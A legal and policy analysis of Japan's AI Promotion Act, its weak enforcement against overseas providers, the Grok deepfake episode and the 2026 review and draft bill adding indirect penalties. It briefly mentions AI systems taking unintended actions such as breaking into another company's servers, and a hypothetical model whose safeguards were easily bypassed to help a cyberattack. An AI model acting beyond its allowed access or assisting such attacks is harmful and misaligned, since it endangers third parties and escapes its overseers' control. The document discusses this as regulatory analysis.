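Existing law is stronger against the employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, whether or not the employer used software, and the labour minister can demand a report, with a small fine for refusing. The law on personal information regulates how the vendor and the employers handle applicants' data but is not designed to test whether a score is fair. The AI Promotion Act adds a reason for officials to question the vendor, who knows how the model works. A vendor with large Japanese customers would probably answer, if only because those customers would soon ask the same questions.

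On 7 April 2026, the cabinet approved a bill to amend the personal information law, which could make the law more important to AI developers. The bill does not single out generative AI, but according to the law firm Miyake's note *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), it would affect how companies collect training data, develop and fine-tune models, and use outside contractors.

### An overseas chatbot whose maker does not answer

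Suppose instead that a foreign company with no office in Japan runs a chatbot that invents criminal accusations against real people there.

1. The false accusations damage people's reputations, so the government has an infringement to analyse.
2. The Cabinet Office writes to the company to ask about its safeguards and gets no reply. The company has failed in its duty under Article 7, assuming the duty reaches a business with no presence in Japan, but the Act attaches no consequence to this.
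3. Officials carry on without the company. They can test the chatbot, collect complaints, seek technical help from AISI, and question Japanese firms that have built services on the same model. They may learn a good deal about what the chatbot does and much less about why.
4. They send guidance to the company and warn the public. Being named would matter to a company that hopes to sell to Japanese firms or ministries, and very little to one that does not.
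5. If the company still does nothing, the government has no power under the Act to fine it or block the service.

The victims could sue for defamation, though enforcing a judgment abroad may be slow and expensive. The state has a better option in the personal information law, which applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan in order to serve them. Under that law, the privacy regulator can demand reports and issue orders backed by criminal penalties, so it has firmer powers over an overseas AI company than the Headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister does.

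But the privacy regulator can use those powers only to deal with personal data. If the chatbot were helping users plan cyberattacks instead of inventing stories about people, the police could pursue the attackers, but the personal information law would do little to help officials find out how the developer had tested its model.

### The guidelines and the investigations so far

On 19 December 2025 the government issued the Article 13 guidelines, whose title translates roughly as "guidelines on ensuring the appropriateness of research, development and use of AI-related technology". The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the government had rushed the consultation on them. It made the same complaint in June 2026, when the public had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second Basic Plan, and asked for a comment period of about a month. Such short consultations are awkward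 for a policy that depends on companies following guidelines voluntarily.

A related draft code on generative AI covers intellectual property and transparency. It uses a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. The draft stated that it took account of the Act's aims, but in January 2026 the same federation asked what would count as an adequate explanation and which article the code was based on. Article 13 is the obvious candidate, since it covers "other necessary measures" as well as guidelines. The federation also wanted companies to be able to use their existing corporate governance and securities reports instead of a new format.

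The best-known test of the government's approach to a harmful use of AI came that same month. People had been using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements but had not yet received a response, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama (2026), carrying a Kyodo story, reported that the government had also asked X how it planned to deal with the problem and might issue guidance based on the AI law if nothing improved.

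It is unclear whether this was an investigation under Article 16. The facts fit the article, since people had already suffered an infringement and the government was asking a business for information. But officials said that guidance under the Act might follow, which suggests that the request was an informal step before it. Reuters called it a probe, which could mean either a formal investigation or an informal request.

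The episode is also poor evidence that such requests work. Two days before Onoda spoke, Musk's company xAI announced that it was blocking Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for all users of X. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the change to widespread criticism. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but it can't be credited with the change.

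An outline dated 18 November 2026 provides firmer evidence that the government has used Article 16. In it, the working group wrote that the state had conducted investigations under the article and that some businesses had not cooperated, 日本時事新聞 reported. The group gave this as one of its reasons for considering binding rules. It did not identify the businesses or the investigations. X is an obvious guess because it had not replied by mid-January, but it may have replied later.

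The working group's outline did not name any companies that refused to help, although it would have been a natural place to do so. Onoda, however, had spoken publicly about X while the government was still waiting for the company's reply. In January 2025 officials had described a different order, in which the government would publish a business's name only after investigating it and giving it guidance.

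## Whether the law needs penalties: the Diet debate and the 2026 review

The government submitted its AI bill to the Diet in February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. The lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution on the bill on 24 April, and the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted one on 27 May. Such resolutions tell the government how to apply a law. They carry political weight but are not binding. Both committees told the government to study what it could do about businesses that ignored its advice, and the review that began in October 2026 is largely about that question.

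### What the two committees asked for

The lower house committee's resolution, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), has 15 points. The upper house committee's resolution of the same title (2025) has 20 points and repeats most of those 15.

Both committees asked the government to promote research into AI alignment, which they described as making AI work in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The Act has no equivalent provision, and its principles do not obviously cover systems that behave badly despite their developers' good intentions.

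Second, the committees said that the Basic Plan, the guidelines and other AI policy should take full account of the benefits of adopting AI, and not only try to minimise risk. The government had little need for this reminder, since it was passing a law to promote AI, but officials can cite it against guidelines that consider only the dangers.

On sexual deepfakes, especially those made from images of children, both committees wanted strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and more requests to websites to delete illegal material. They also told the government to study how to make these measures more effective. The upper house committee also wanted to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints.

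The committees noted that foreign companies supplied most of the generative AI used in Japan and that its output in Japanese had problems. They asked government and industry to develop domestic services based on Japanese-language models and to prepare the data for them.

Most of the upper house's additions concern the side effects of promoting AI. Its committee asked for analysis of AI's effect on jobs, retraining for new kinds of work, and care that efficiency gains were not used as an excuse to cut staff. It also wanted data centres planned around the electricity supply, and proper information for residents worried about waste heat or loss of sunlight.

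### The arguments over a law without penalties

The case for relying on cooperation is reasonable. Officials need technical information that only the companies have, and a company that fears punishment may have its lawyers answer and disclose as little as possible. Both committees told officials to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much work or disclosure from businesses.

The lower house committee asked the government to study effective measures against businesses that rejected guidance on matters that could pose a serious risk, and to act on the results. The upper house committee made the same request without limiting it to serious risks, and included overseas businesses. It also wanted a system for detecting accidents, or the possibility of one, early. This went beyond Article 16's clause on analysing cases, which covers only infringements that have already happened.

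A second dispute was whether existing law was enough. Defenders of existing law could argue that a new AI offence would add little, since the criminal code already covers a deepfake that defames someone. The committees accepted this as a starting point for sexual deepfakes but left open whether it was enough. They asked the government to consider new legislation, if necessary, on intellectual property and publicity rights (a person's control over the commercial use of their name or likeness). The upper house committee treated discrimination mainly as a technical problem. It called for research into reducing bias and for companies to prevent inappropriate outputs, but not for a new ban.

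The Diet passed the law without binding rules, but both committees told the government to consider regulation if a new risk emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle well, with stricter rules for greater risks.

Foreign companies are the hardest case for either approach. A penalty may achieve no more than a nonbinding request against a company with no staff or assets in Japan, and a company that wants Japanese customers has some reason to cooperate anyway. The upper house committee gave a sensible but vague answer, calling for stronger international cooperation and a search for measures that would work.

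Some businesses had worried that even a light law would discourage innovation, mainly through open-ended requests for information. Besides the limits on burdens and disclosure, the committees asked the government to reduce duplicate reporting for companies that already file reports under the Hiroshima Process. Personal use of generative AI has risen since the Act passed, with no sign that the law put people off. But the Act requires so little of companies that its record is almost no evidence of how they would react to binding duties.

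### What the government has acted on

The government acted fastest on the requests about its own organisation. Both committees had asked for an expert panel to advise the Headquarters, whose members would understand AI's ethical, legal and social problems. The panel first met on 19 September 2025, less than three weeks after the Act came fully into force. The Cabinet Office's summary of that meeting, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), lists a law professor and two practising lawyers among the members.

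The committees also wanted constant review of the Act, the plan and the guidelines. In the second Basic Plan of July 2026, the cabinet promised to keep the Act under constant review. The following month, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) told clients in *日本のAI法制* that the current system was an interim stage. It also warned companies not to conclude from the Act's lack of penalties that they had nothing to do, since the guidelines fill in much of what the Act leaves out.

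Progress on the more specific requests is harder to judge:

- **Sexual deepfakes.** The Cabinet Office pressed X over Grok's images in January 2026. That fits the request to put pressure on site operators, but it is not the study of stronger measures that the committees wanted.
- **Japanese-language models.** The second Basic Plan's aim of "AI Sovereignty" has the same purpose of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers.
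- **Alignment.** The plan to double the staff of AISI should improve safety testing. Testing can find bad behaviour, but alignment research also has to work out how to prevent it.
- **Benefits as well as risks.** Both Basic Plans give ample space to the benefits.

The requests on uncooperative businesses and on risk-based regulation had to wait for the review.

### The review begins

The Act's review clause, supplementary Article 2, sets no deadline, and the government started its review less than 14 months after the Act came fully into force. According to 日本時事新聞, the reason given in the papers setting up the working group was growing concern that highly capable AI could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behavior.

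George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the seven-member group, which sits under the expert panel. Three members, Naoto Ikegai, Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura, co-wrote the LDP draft and later approved the Interim Report. Less than two years after approving the report, they were helping to design the kind of binding rules it had left out. The other three members are a computer scientist, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren.

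At the first meeting, on 28 October 2026, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation was no longer adequate. Several members warned against overregulation. One said that an AI law should not try to cover every risk, since privacy rules and sector laws could deal with many of them. Another thought that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules covered them. A third concern was that rules the government could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms.

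Members also raised stricter options, including emergency orders where public safety was at stake and punishing a dangerous act without first issuing an order. They asked what to do about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, when nobody knows who developed them.

On 11 November the secretariat proposed a way to keep the law narrow. It divided AI into four categories by performance and type of risk, and recommended binding rules for only one of them.

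| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of performance | Binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The group's outline of 18 November follows this plan. The group wrote that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that regulating AI development or use as such would not be appropriate. The specified risks are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

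Copyright, discrimination and sexual deepfakes therefore stay under existing laws and guidelines. These were among the most concrete worries in the two Diet resolutions, and the amendment would do little about them. A repeat of the Grok affair, for example, would probably fall outside the new duties even if the model were highly capable. The working group has responded to the request for regulation of new and serious risks, and left the other concerns to ministries and later bills.

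### Who would be covered

The outline has two tests for coverage, 日本時事新聞 reports. The first is whether an AI system is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm. The group would consider exempting systems whose design makes them low-risk, such as those built for one narrow purpose. The second is whether people in Japan use the service "to a certain extent". If they do, the law should cover its provider wherever the company is based.

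If a bank builds a customer chatbot on an American developer's most capable model, both companies have the same duty to cooperate under Article 7 of the present Act. The outline would require the developer to put safeguards in place, but probably not the bank, because the group was wary of imposing the same obligations on companies that merely build in a model the law already covers. This division is sensible because the bank cannot retrain the model.

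The performance test still has no numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California and other American states use 10^26 in their frontier AI laws. At the first meeting, a member argued that the computing power needed for training would fall and that Japan should also measure what models can do. Measuring capabilities would address the council's earlier objection that some capable models are not especially large. But companies would find a capability test harder to apply to their own models before release than a computing threshold, so Japan may need the threshold as a first filter and tests by AISI for doubtful cases.

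The test of domestic use has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure the danger a company poses. The group chose it partly so that companies would know they had obligations, and a company can count its Japanese customers. But an attacker abroad could use a model with hardly any Japanese users to hack a Japanese hospital, and the model's provider might fall outside the law.

The outline also concerns companies that provide AI services. A model that a developer is still testing internally seems to be outside it, even though members had pointed out that gap in October. The secretariat listed research, development and service provision as stages that still needed discussion.

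### How the "indirect" penalty would work

The outline proposes that the law include a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, powers to recommend and order, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. A company would be punished for refusing to respond to the state, but not for poor safety measures alone. The group called this an "indirect" penalty because it does not punish the way a company develops or uses AI.

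Imagine that a widely used model gives detailed help to someone attacking a power company's network:

1. The provider reports the incident, or the government learns of it another way and demands a report. Refusing to report could bring a penalty.
2. Officials, probably with AISI's help, find that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass. The provider has failed in its safety duty, but it pays nothing for this.
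3. The government recommends specific improvements. If the provider makes them, the matter ends there.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to act.
5. If it disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

The outline is inconsistent about whether ignoring a recommendation carries a penalty. In one passage the group describes penalties for companies that do not follow recommendations or requests for reports, but its list of contents attaches penalties only to reporting duties and orders. Later news agency accounts also attach the penalty to the order, so ignoring a recommendation probably carries no penalty by itself.

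The reporting duty does not quite fit the label either. A provider that concealed a serious incident could presumably be penalized before the government had asked it for anything. This makes sense, because officials can't ask about an incident they haven't heard of, but it is closer to direct punishment than the group's description suggests.

The main advantage of an indirect penalty is fairness to companies. Nobody can yet write a complete list of adequate safeguards for a frontier model, and a company would struggle to obey a criminal law that only required it to be safe enough. An order can specify exactly what the company must fix. Japan's personal information law already works in a similar way.

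The disadvantage is that a provider faces no penalty for its first failure, so it could save money on safeguards, wait for the government to object, and then comply. This is tolerable for small failures that companies can correct, but much less so for the mass-casualty attacks that the amendment is meant to help prevent. The emergency orders and direct penalties that members raised in October would suit that danger better, but the outline of 18 November relies mainly on indirect penalties.

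### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic went furthest in supporting binding rules. It told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and backed clear rules and government oversight limited to the developers of the most advanced models. These could include mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to be valid in several countries, and reports under the Hiroshima Process to count towards any legal duty.

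Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also asked for safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country, or whether its models were open-weight.

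SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also worried that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the companies taking precautions in Japan would carry the whole burden and be at a competitive disadvantage.

All three companies have commercial reasons for these positions. Anthropic already faces duties in Europe and California, so a compatible Japanese law might add little to its costs while binding its rivals. A law that covered foreign providers would help SB Intuitions compete with larger American firms. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, and Anthropic's position weakens the claim that binding rules must drive developers away.

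The outline gives the companies much of what they wanted, including alignment with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and coverage of overseas providers. It fits less well with Google's request to limit incident reports to actual damage. The working group thought the government had to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or was likely to occur. The council had asked for the same thing in December 2024. A near miss is often the best warning the government will get, so the working group has the better argument on this point.

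### The draft bill of 27 November

The outline of a draft bill followed on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the story, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), adds that AI operators would have to report serious incidents. The government could issue recommendations and orders, and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders.

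According to a Kyodo report summarised by the Chinese technology site IT Home in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), the safety measures would require providers to make their systems refuse questions about subjects such as cyberattack methods or making biological weapons. Providers would also have to prevent AI systems from taking unintended actions, such as breaking into another company's servers. The second requirement would take Japanese law beyond misuse and towards the problem of control, which the two Diet committees had raised as "alignment". People who only use AI would not face penalties.

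The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. According to an earlier Kyodo report, relayed in IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), the government planned to publish its full reform proposals by the end of 2026. The Diet's next ordinary session would normally open in January. The bill still needs a definition of highly capable AI and a numerical threshold for use in Japan.

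Neither Jiji nor Kyodo mentions prison terms, on-site inspections or a power to publish companies' names, and neither gives an amount for the fines. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while the American state laws that the working group studied cap fines at $1 million. A fine that small would hardly affect the largest developers. The order itself might matter more to them, because Japanese banks and ministries would be reluctant to keep buying from a company that was openly defying it.
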